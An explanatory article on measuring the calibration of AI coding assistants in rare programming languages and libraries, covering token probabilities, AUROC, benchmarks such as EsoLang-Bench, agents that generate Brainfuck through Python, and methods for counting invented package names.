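# Calibration of coding assistants in rare programming languages and libraries

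## What calibration means for a coding assistant

A coding assistant is software that writes code from a request in ordinary language or continues code a programmer has started. GitHub Copilot is one example, and general chat assistants also do this. An assistant is calibrated if its confidence in a piece of code matches how often code given that level of confidence is correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting. On days when a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time.

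Calibration matters most where mistakes are common, which for coding assistants means in rare languages and libraries that have little public code for a model to train on. (Research papers call these "low-resource" or "low-frequency".) *CodeChemist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small code model solved 63.9% of a set of short problems in Python but 34.1% in Lua, a much rarer scripting language, though the gap is smaller for stronger models. If an assistant's confidence falls along with its accuracy, a tool could direct the programmer to the doubtful lines. Otherwise, the programmer can't tell wrong answers from right ones until the program fails.

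### Libraries, packages and invented names

Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or sending files to a server. Developers publish a library as a package in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. A command such as `pip install`, followed by the package's name, downloads it. The program then uses the library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions the library offers, with their names and arguments. A function is a named operation, and its arguments are the values the program gives it. The program must use the exact names that the library's developers chose.

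Take a made-up case. A programmer asks an assistant for code that uploads a report to online storage, first with boto3, Amazon's widely used library for its cloud services, and then with nimbusdrop, a fictional library released last month. The assistant answers:

```python
# with boto3
storage = boto3.client("s3")
storage.upload_file("report.pdf", "archive", "report.pdf")

# with nimbusdrop
storage = nimbusdrop.Client()
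storage.upload_file("report.pdf", "archive", "report.pdf")
```

Both answers look finished, but only the first works. The second stops with an error because nimbusdrop's upload function is called `put`, and the library has no `upload_file`. Python reports the missing name only when it reaches that line, so the error may go unnoticed for weeks in a program that uploads its report at the end of the month.

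In the second answer, the model calls `upload_file`, a function that does not exist. Models also invent packages, and the literature calls both invented functions and invented packages "hallucinated". Real cases look much like this fictional one. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of `np.linear_regression`, a function that NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, does not have. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows a model calling `get_latest_upgrade_details` on a little-used Microsoft cloud service whose real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Part of the problem is that the invented name is arguably better than the real one.

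Plenty of wrong code contains nothing invented. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) offer a practical test for invention, which is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing the things it refers to. An off-by-one error in a sorting routine can be repaired this way, since the method is real and only a number needs to change, but an import of a module that never existed cannot.

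Estimates of how often models invent things depend on what each study counts. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, counted errors such as missing functions, missing arguments and misused data types, and found at least one such error in 8.1% to 40% of answers to Python tasks that need a library. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, counted only invented packages, which made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions from five leading models. Both results are for popular languages.

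### Tokens and their probabilities

A coding assistant generates code with a language model, which writes in tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are fragments of text such as `upload`, `_file` or an opening bracket. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) formally describes a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A token probability is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote.

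These probabilities start as raw scores, one per token in the vocabulary. If token *k* has score *l*ₖ, its probability is

exp(*l*ₖ/τ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is a setting called temperature. With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software simply takes the top-scoring token every time. The probability used for sampling therefore depends on a setting as well as on what the model learned.

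Each probability is also conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose that after `storage.` the model gives `upload` a probability of 0.60, and that after `storage.upload` it gives `_file` a probability of 0.90. The probability of `upload_file` is then 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.54.

That 0.54 is the model's estimate of how likely the text is to continue that way, which can differ widely from the chance that the function exists. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) found that Codex, an early code model, was well calibrated at predicting the next token. But of the whole lines to which another model, GPT-3.5, gave an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the project's tests. Both models are old, but the gap between likely text and working code does not depend on their age.

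A single wrong token can ruin a program, whereas a reader can usually understand a sentence with a wrong word in it. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) introduces the term "token fragility" for this. If a line has nineteen tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, in the middle of a function name, with a probability of 0.30, the average is still above 0.95. A confidence score is a single number from 0 to 1, taken as the estimated probability that the generated code is correct. It can be computed from token probabilities in different ways, and some methods, such as averaging, can give a high score even when one crucial token is likely to be wrong.

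### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers a confidence score of 0.8 each. If it is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. If 55 are right, it is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. The same must hold for other scores, so about 30 of every 100 answers scored 0.3 should be right. Calibration can be judged only across a group of answers, not from a single one.

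A coding assistant can be well calibrated across all its answers but overconfident in a rare language. Suppose it gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, 90 in Python and 10 in a rare language. If 77 of the Python answers and 3 of the others are right, the total is 80, which matches the stated confidence. But a programmer who works only in the rare language gets answers that are labeled 80% and are right only 30% of the time.

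Measuring calibration also requires a rule for what counts as correct. Spiess and colleagues used two rules: the completion passes the tests, or it exactly matches the original programmer's line. About half of the GPT-3.5 completions that passed the tests did not match the original. The same confidence scores can therefore look better calibrated under one rule than under the other.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it can be low even when calibration is perfect. If an assistant gets 30 answers out of 100 right and gives each answer a confidence score of 0.3, its accuracy is poor but its scores match that accuracy. This might be quite a good outcome for a rare language.

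Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct code above incorrect code, regardless of the score's numerical values. A score can be calibrated without discriminating at all. GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of one set of short Python problems, and Spiess and colleagues point out that a system reporting 0.72 for every answer would show almost no calibration error on those problems. However, that score would not help a programmer decide which answers to check.

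The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would leave the AUROC unchanged because the order would stay the same, even though each score would then represent half the original probability.

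Calibration matters when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. Under the usual rule of treating anyone with a risk above 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other overestimated risk and selected 206. Similarly, a software team that reviews all code scoring below 0.7 needs the scores to be accurate as probabilities. If the team instead reviews the ten lowest-scoring answers each day, it needs only discrimination, because the rule uses only the ranking of the scores.

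### Two hypotheses about scarce training data

One hypothesis is that a model's confidence falls when its training data contained little of a language or library. A handful of example files gives the model little basis for ranking `put` above `send`, `store` or `upload`. It spreads probability across many possible names, so whichever one it writes has a low token probability. Wang and colleagues state that rare languages tend to produce "flat" output distributions, but they give this as a reason for a design choice and do not measure it.

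Jain and colleagues measured something related, which is how improbable the model StarCoder2-15B found the correct function name at the point where it belonged. The model found names that appeared ten or fewer times in its training data harder to predict than names that appeared a hundred or more times. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. The correct name may be improbable because the model spread probability across many names, or because it assigned nearly all of it to a single wrong name.

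*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) deals with "arbitrary" facts, which cannot be worked out from anything else in the training data. It proves that, under stated assumptions, a model that meets a certain calibration condition must produce false facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives another lower bound from the same share, and adds that large models seldom err on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

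Whether nimbusdrop's authors chose `put` or `send` is close to an arbitrary fact. So invention alone is no sign of bad calibration. A model that gives `upload` a probability of 0.25, and is wrong three times in four when it does so, is behaving as a calibrated predictor should. (The calibration in the theorem concerns the model's distribution over statements, which is a different thing from a score for whether a program passes its tests.)

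The rival hypothesis is that confidence barely changes, because the model carries over naming habits from familiar libraries. Code for nimbusdrop looks like code for other storage libraries, many of which have an `upload_file` function, so the model may give that name a confidence of 0.95. These habits often lead to the right name. For example, a library with `list_users` and `list_groups` very probably has `list_roles` too. But function names are only partly systematic, and a model that predicts the systematic part well could be badly overconfident about the arbitrary part.

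Some evidence suggests that models carry names over from other languages and platforms. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) collected names of Rust packages (crates) that models had invented. Excluding misplaced names of real Rust modules, 38.9% of the invented names that recurred more than ten times clearly belonged to another setting, such as `queryparser` from Python and `winuser` from Windows. The paper also reports that 86% of invented occurrences were within five character edits of a real crate's name. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because short names are often within five edits of something in a large registry. Some of the most common "inventions", such as `trefcell` and `thashset`, look like the Rust types `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray letter in front, probably from a fault in extracting the names.

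Dasu and colleagues instead planted fictional names in requests to 17 models. The models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but they accepted a fictional npm package with a correctly spelled, ordinary-looking name 94% of the time. An unfamiliar name that follows the usual pattern seems to cause little uncertainty. But the user supplied the name in these tests, and neither this study nor that of Zheng and colleagues recorded token probabilities, so the second hypothesis is also still open.

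If the first explanation is right, token probabilities should dip at names from rare libraries, and the assistant could remain well calibrated even as it becomes less accurate. If the second is right, confidence should stay roughly level while accuracy drops. A mixture is possible and perhaps more likely than either, with confidence falling less than accuracy. The assistant would then be overconfident in rare languages, though its scores would still rank good code above bad. Recalibration, which adjusts scores afterwards using examples whose correctness is known, might correct much of that overconfidence.

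### What the developer sees

A model's token probabilities could be well calibrated and still be of no use to a developer who sees only the code. A function name that the model wrote with a probability of 0.25 looks the same as one it wrote with a probability of 0.99. Code has no equivalent of the word "probably", so any doubt has to go in a comment.

According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek let programmers retrieve token probabilities, as logarithms. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that some closed models don't provide them. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that developers may rely implicitly on a model's confidence when they decide whether to trust its code. If they aren't shown a confidence score, they have to judge mostly by how finished the code looks.

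An assistant can also state its certainty in words or figures. This stated confidence is itself generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities, and it does not reliably appear when a developer needs it. Dasu and colleagues classified the answers in which the 17 models they tested had made something up, whether a package or an impossible algorithm. About 66% had no caveat, and another 19% warned that the thing might not exist or be possible but supplied the code anyway. These shares are approximate, since the automatic judge and the human labellers agreed on the type of answer only 67% of the time. The better models added caveats more often. The three that made things up least included caveats in 29% of their made-up answers, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

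One request in the study asked for help with an npm package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an installation command, a usage example, a list of configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered the same request as if the package existed. Another model, asked about a fictional package for cleaning up user-submitted HTML, described it as a Microsoft product, which removes the most obvious reason to check whether it exists.

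## Choosing the languages and libraries to test

Both hypotheses concern code that was scarce in a model's training data, so researchers must first show that a language or library was scarce. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate scarcity from public code. They also need problems that the assistant sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, because if every answer is right or every answer is wrong, they can't test whether the assistant is more confident when it is right.

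### Measuring rarity

The most direct estimate of how rare a language is comes from its share of a public training corpus. The largest such corpus is The Stack v2, which collects code from GitHub and dozens of other sources. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten of the corpus's 619 languages account for over 90% of it. JavaScript has 17.04% and Python 3.56%, against 0.53% for Lua, 0.35% for R, 0.10% for Julia (a language for scientific computing) and 0.07% for Fortran. *Agnostics* sets the limit for a rare language at 0.5% but also includes Lua, which is slightly above it.

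These shares are rough. The corpus holds about 36 times as much Python as Julia according to the percentages, but about 100 times as much according to the sizes given elsewhere in the same paper (about 200 GB and 2 GB).

Counting public projects is quicker. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counted the GitHub repositories (project folders) tagged with each language's name on 4 May 2026. Python had 684,596. Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands, had 2,028, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays, had 11. Tagging is optional, and the paper argues that this undercounts every language equally, so the ratios hold. That seems doubtful, because a repository tagged "brainfuck" may well contain an interpreter written in C and hardly any Brainfuck. The tags give one Brainfuck repository for about every 340 Python repositories, but *Frontier Coding Agents Use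 Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) counted files by extension and found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. Both counts rank Brainfuck well above Shakespeare, and that order is probably all a tester can rely on.

Models also learn from sources other than public code. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, had a model translate Python functions into rare languages and kept the translations that passed tests as new training data. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had models practise contest problems in a rare language, with an automatic checker rewarding each correct program. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, went from solving 0% of a separate set of Fortran problems to solving 15%. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model,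 solved 6%, or 12% with extended reasoning. A particular model can therefore be well practised in a language that is rare on GitHub. A count of public files would not have shown this improvement, because nobody wrote new Fortran for the training.

For libraries, the useful count is how often each function occurs. Even a popular library like boto3 contains obscure functions, because some of the Amazon services it reaches have few users. Jain and colleagues could sort function names by frequency because StarCoder2's training data is public. Such a count has to include the library's name. Otherwise the count for a rare library's `upload` will include every other `upload` in the corpus.

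Testers can use a library's release date instead of the count. If the library first appeared after a model's training cutoff (the date of its newest training material), the model can't have learned the library's names. This works for the fictional nimbusdrop. A new version of a well-known library is a different test, because the model has seen the old function names many times and may use one that has since changed. Testers should keep the two cases apart, since the model could be unsure about a new library but quite certain about an outdated name.

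A private language is the cleanest case because the company that owns it can be fairly sure that the unpublished language is missing from public code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) uses the term "no-resource" for languages with virtually no training data, which often arise in companies that build a language for their own use. However, the company has to write all the problems and tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

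### Benchmarks that cover many languages

MultiPL-E, from 2023, is the established benchmark for comparing languages. It translates HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests that check what each function returns. A separate program of about 500 lines converts the problem statements and tests into each of its 18 languages. A model then writes the function in the target language, which counts as correct if it passes the translated tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues consider the benchmark too easy for leading models, though small ones still struggle. Qwen 3 8B solved 63% of the problems in Lua, 53% in Julia and 44% in R.

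Translated tasks use lists, numbers and text of the kind Python has, and they can be solved without the target language's own libraries, which is a serious limitation here. People choose R largely for its statistics packages, but a translated R task might ask whether a number is prime. A model could do well on such tasks and still use many functions that don't exist when writing a real R script.

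McEval (2024) covers 40 languages and uses human annotators to prepare the problems in each one instead of translating them. It checks most answers by running tests, but most of its tasks are short, self-contained functions.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues built Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, which checks only the text a program prints instead of using function tests, so the checker works the same way for every language. Its 499 programming-contest problems come from LiveCodeBench, and each requires a complete program that reads some text and prints an answer. To add a language, a tester writes a configuration file of four or five lines with instructions for installing the language and running a program. Adding OCaml and Fortran took the team about an hour each.

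The table shows how often three models solved these problems on the first attempt. All three are much weaker than current models, so the differences between languages are more informative than the absolute rates.

| Language | Share of The Stack v2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 32B | DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| R | 0.35% | 13% | 17% | 9% |
| Julia | 0.10% | 22% | 26% | 12% |
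| Fortran | 0.07% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| OCaml | not given | 7% | 2% | 7% |

Contest problems don't require third-party packages either, but they do use a language's built-in functions, which models often get wrong. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had another model label the faults in OCaml programs written by Qwen 3 4B, and it found misused built-in functions in 60% of them.

Benchmarks made from real projects use libraries far more heavily, but they cover common languages. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from widely used Python projects, and a model must change the project's code so that its tests pass. Multi-SWE-bench (2025) does the same for seven other languages, including Java, Go and Rust. GitChameleon (2024) tests whether a model can write Python code that works with a stated version of a library, by running the code against that version. Anyone testing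 a rare language together with its real libraries will probably have to write the tasks.

### Separating rarity from difficulty

An assistant can score low in a language that is hard to write but not rare. Rust is hard because its compiler rejects programs that break strict rules about memory, but there is plenty of public Rust code. Lua is small and simple and has much less public code. In Rust, an assistant may get every function name right and still make errors of logic, while in Lua it may write a correct loop around a call to a function that doesn't exist.

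The scores in the table don't follow the languages' shares of the corpus either. Julia has less than a third of R's share, yet all three models did better in Julia. Fortran's share is close to Julia's, but the models did far worse in Fortran. The test itself may partly explain R's low scores. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues note that R has three ways to run a program and three sets of functions for input, with only one portable way to read the text that these problems supply. Few people use R for that kind of program.

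It therefore helps to choose languages in which rarity and difficulty don't rise together. If an assistant is overconfident in Lua but not in Rust, which is harder but more common, difficulty can't easily explain the difference, but rarity might. If it is overconfident in both, its confidence may simply not fall enough on hard tasks of any kind. Comparing common and rare functions within one library controls for difficulty even better, because the language and the type of task stay the same.

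Sharma and Chopra tested an extreme case of rarity: esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. They wrote 80 problems at four levels, from adding two integers to classical algorithms such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program must pass all six of a problem's test cases. The models received the language's documentation with each problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. Across five models and five ways of prompting, the best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98, whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any esoteric language. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and 0% in Whitespace, which is written entirely in spaces,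 tabs and line breaks.

Using the same problems in every language rules out the explanation that the problems were too hard, but the languages themselves may have been too hard to write in. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, but a Brainfuck program has to read each number digit by digit, handle minus signs and carries in cells that hold values from 0 to 255, and turn the result back into characters. In reply, Sharma and Chopra point to AI systems that solve olympiad mathematics and open research problems, and argue that difficulty alone doesn't push accuracy down to single digits. Those systems show that AI can solve hard problems, but they don't have to write their solutions in a language as difficult as Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving what causes the low accuracy would take an experiment with an artificial language, in which researchers hold the syntax fixed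 and vary how much of the language a model sees in training.

A test set should also include some rare languages that resemble common ones and some that don't. Three worked examples raised the average score on EsoLang-Bench by only 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Habits carried over from common languages, which are suspected of causing confident inventions, can thus also raise accuracy.

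### A single answer and an agent with an interpreter

In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to six coding agents. An agent is a model in a program that lets it edit files, run code and correct its work over many steps. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, with unlimited trial runs and up to three submissions per problem. Each submission returned only the number of tests passed, out of six. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

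| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

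Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting. It solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems with a single answer, 6.2% when it could revise its program up to five times after receiving the interpreter's output, and 98.8% as an agent. The six agents all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses familiar Python projects.

Brainfuck has about 16 times as many tagged repositories as Whitespace, but every agent did better in Whitespace. Once an agent can run its code, a language's difficulty seems to matter more than its rarity.

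The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck code, a strategy called metaprogramming. Brainfuck has no names for stored values, so a program has to reach each one by moving a pointer the right number of cells left or right, and one miscount ruins everything after it. The agents' Python code named each cell, tracked the pointer and printed the necessary symbols. An agent could ask for the cell called `carry`, for example, and a small function would calculate how many steps to move. On the problem of adding two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed all six tests. It kept the generator's functions and used them on later problems, although nothing in the instructions had suggested this approach.

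Sharma and colleagues then forbade the strategy. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The generators didn't have to be in Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with ones written in Rust. The drop may somewhat overstate the strategy's effect, because the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' command-line access, which has other uses.

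Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice to use generators. It solved 64 when the researchers put a small library of ready-made generator functions in its workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

Anyone measuring calibration should therefore test the whole tool in the form that developers use. Suppose a team finds that single answers in a rare language are right 6% of the time and adjusts the confidence scores to match. Those scores will be far too low if developers use an agent that is right 99% of the time. It is more dangerous to base the scores on the agent's accuracy and apply them to one-shot completions in an editor, because the scores will be too high and the developer gets none of the agent's checking. The kinds of errors also differ, since an agent that runs its code will catch most invented functions, and its remaining mistakes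 are more likely to be ones that its trial runs didn't reach.

Metaprogramming makes token probabilities harder to interpret. An agent may write Python that generates the Brainfuck program it delivers. High token probabilities would then reflect the agent's familiarity with Python, and they might be a poor guide to whether the Brainfuck program works.

*CangjieBench* (2026), a benchmark for the young general-purpose language Cangjie, compares four set-ups: the model answers directly, answers with a short syntax summary, answers with retrieved documentation or code, or works as an agent that can read the documentation and run the compiler. A company that gives its assistant a syntax summary should measure calibration with that summary included.

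*Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, compares retrieval, agentic designs, tool calling (in which the model can call outside programs) and generation guided by feedback. The results suggest that the benefit of each set-up depends on how common the language is. Tool calling helped more in rare languages. Retrieval and agentic designs helped more in common ones, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the models' greater familiarity with those languages. These categories overlap. The agents that succeeded in Brainfuck relied on tools throughout, so their success does not necessarily contradict this finding. A gap between Python and a rare language measured without tools may shrink once the assistant has them.

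### Leaked problems and faulty harnesses

Benchmark problems leak into training data, which is known as contamination. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and current models have almost certainly seen its solutions. Translating the problems into Lua removes only part of this advantage, because a model can recall the Python solution and rewrite it. Far more solutions are published in Python than in Lua, so contamination can also make the gap between the languages look wider than it would be on new problems.

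LiveCodeBench records when each contest problem was published, so testers can avoid problems a model may have seen in training by using only those published after the model's cutoff. Its sixth version ends in April 2025, so a model trained on later data may have seen any of its problems.

Esoteric languages offer some protection against contamination while nobody has a commercial reason to train on them, but that protection weakens once a benchmark becomes well known. Sharma and colleagues call the tests in their agent study private, although they loaded them from the public EsoLang-Bench dataset. The strongest agents they tested used models from February and March 2026, around the time the benchmark appeared, so those models are unlikely to have trained on it. A tester would have to check whether models released since then have.

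The harness, meaning the software that runs and grades the answers, can also be wrong. The 0% for Whitespace in EsoLang-Bench deserves suspicion. By the paper's own description, the language ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected programs as soon as it met a visible character. Models tend to put formatting marks or a sentence of introduction around their code, and any such answer failed whatever followed. (A more tolerant interpreter might not have saved many of them, since the spaces and line breaks in an English sentence are themselves Whitespace commands.)

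The three worked examples that the models received for Whitespace were problems from the test itself, including "Hello World" and the addition of two integers. A model that only copied them should have solved 3 of the 80 problems, or 3.8%, but all five models scored zero. Perhaps they couldn't copy invisible characters, but a grading fault would produce the same result. The paper also prints a Shakespeare program, described as verified, that contains the line "You are 72." The instructions in the later agent study give the same line as an example of invalid code.

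Sharma and Chopra rightly ran their own solutions to most of the problems through the harness. A tester can extend this check by wrapping a correct program in the formatting that models usually add and confirming that it still passes. They can also submit a program known to be wrong and confirm that it fails. Harness faults are especially harmful in a calibration study because marking a correct answer as wrong lowers the model's measured accuracy and also makes a confident model look overconfident.

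### Scores near 0% or 100%

Calibration is almost impossible to study if a model solves nothing. AUROC is undefined without at least one correct answer, and a system that gave every answer a confidence of zero would look perfectly calibrated. The same problems arise in reverse if the model solves everything. A handful of successes barely helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4 correct Brainfuck programs out of 80, which gives 304 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to compare, but all of them depend on the same four programs.

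Whether a benchmark is usable therefore depends on the agent being tested. In Brainfuck, Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved almost all of them. Of the six agents, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a reasonable number of both successes and failures in that language, solving 64 of the 80 problems and failing 16. Shakespeare would be suitable for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 56 problems, and GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 17.

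Even then, 80 problems is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's score in Brainfuck runs from 70% to 87%, and a calibration test has to split those 80 answers into smaller groups by confidence. The interval also assumes that the answers are independent, which isn't quite true, because an agent that reuses its own functions can repeat one mistake across many problems.

A tester can bring accuracy into the middle range by choosing easier or harder problems for each language. The choice should be based on a separate trial run, because dropping the problems that a model failed in the main run will make the model look better or worse calibrated than it is. Adjusting the difficulty also means that the languages no longer share the same problems. A study that needs both a fair comparison and mid-range accuracy therefore has to start with a pool large enough to include plenty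 of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard in any of the languages.

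## Counting packages that do not exist

Invented packages are the easiest inventions to check for, because each registry publishes the names of its packages. A tester can extract the package names from an assistant's answers and look them up. But a careless count can be a quarter too high, and the errors affect some languages more than others, so a comparison between a rare language and Python could reflect the counting method more than the assistant.

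### From an answer to a count

Suppose an answer begins with these lines:

```python
# pip install opencv-python
import json
import cv2
import nimbusdrop
```

A simple checker that compares imports with a list of PyPI packages saved last year might wrongly report `json`, `cv2` and `nimbusdrop` as invented. The `json` module comes with Python, so it needs no PyPI entry. Programs use the name `cv2` to import the image library opencv-python. In this example, `nimbusdrop` is a fictional package that is a month old, so last year's list doesn't include it.

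In November 2026, Churilov published a procedure that deals with all three mistakes. It extracts names from install commands and import statements, and drops placeholders, fragments of file paths and names the registry would reject. It then removes the language's built-in modules and uses a table of known import names to match imports to packages, such as `cv2` to opencv-python. The table applies only to imports. If an answer tells the programmer to install a package under its import name, that name remains suspect, because the installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

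Churilov checked the remaining names against the live registry, querying each one through two interfaces in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A package counted as absent only if all four queries failed to find it. If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted it as an invention if it was created after the answer.

Earlier versions of the study used saved lists from 2025 and treated import names as package names. The table adds up the corrections for all five models.

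| Reason for no longer counting a mention as invented | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 906 |
| Name that the registry would reject | 305 |
| Package already existed when the model answered | 299 |
| Existence remained uncertain | 75 |
| Spelling variants and other causes | 7 |
| Total removed, out of 7,955 | 1,592 |

Import names were the largest source of error, although there were only 54 distinct names, repeated about 17 times on average. Churilov had also listed names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them turned out to come only from correct import statements.

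Removing built-in modules made no difference to Churilov's count, but it can make a large difference. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked small models to list useful packages. Removing built-in modules lowered the share of invented packages in Python from 32.3% to 24.7%. In Ruby the difference was only 2.2 percentage points.

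Checking names against an old package list can make newer packages look invented. A late check that ignores creation dates can count some invented names as real packages if they have since been registered. By November, 25 of the names that Churilov's models had invented in April belonged to registered packages.

Churilov's table covers about 1,157 import names, so some errors remain, especially for rare libraries. If a library's import name differs from its package name and isn't in the table, correct code that uses the library is still counted as inventing a package. Researchers studying rare Python libraries can avoid this by installing each one and recording the import names it provides.

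### Rates in Python and JavaScript

Churilov gave five models 39,969 prompts, split evenly between Python and JavaScript. About half were questions from Stack Overflow, and the rest were tasks a language model wrote from package descriptions. The models produced 199,840 answers in April 2026. In the table, "refused" means the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Both, per mention | Both, per answer | Refused |
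|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini invents packages at the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per answer. The first rate is the share of all the package names a model wrote that were invented. The second is the share of all answers, including refusals, that contain at least one invented package. GPT-5.4-mini refused about 12,600 prompts, and each refusal counts as an answer without an invented package.

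Leaving out the refusals changes the order again. About 860 of the roughly 27,400 answers GPT-5.4-mini didn't refuse contained an invented package. That rate of 3.1% is higher than those of Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.4%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (2.7%) but lower than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.7%). Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since the prompts GPT-5.4-mini refused may have been harder or may not have needed code. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

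In a calibration study, the denominator should be the number of items that receive a confidence score. These are package mentions if the tool scores individual package names, and answers, excluding refusals, if it scores whole answers.

Churilov's prompts come from the first large study of invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov concludes that leading models are now about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the open DeepSeek V3.2 no longer lags behind.

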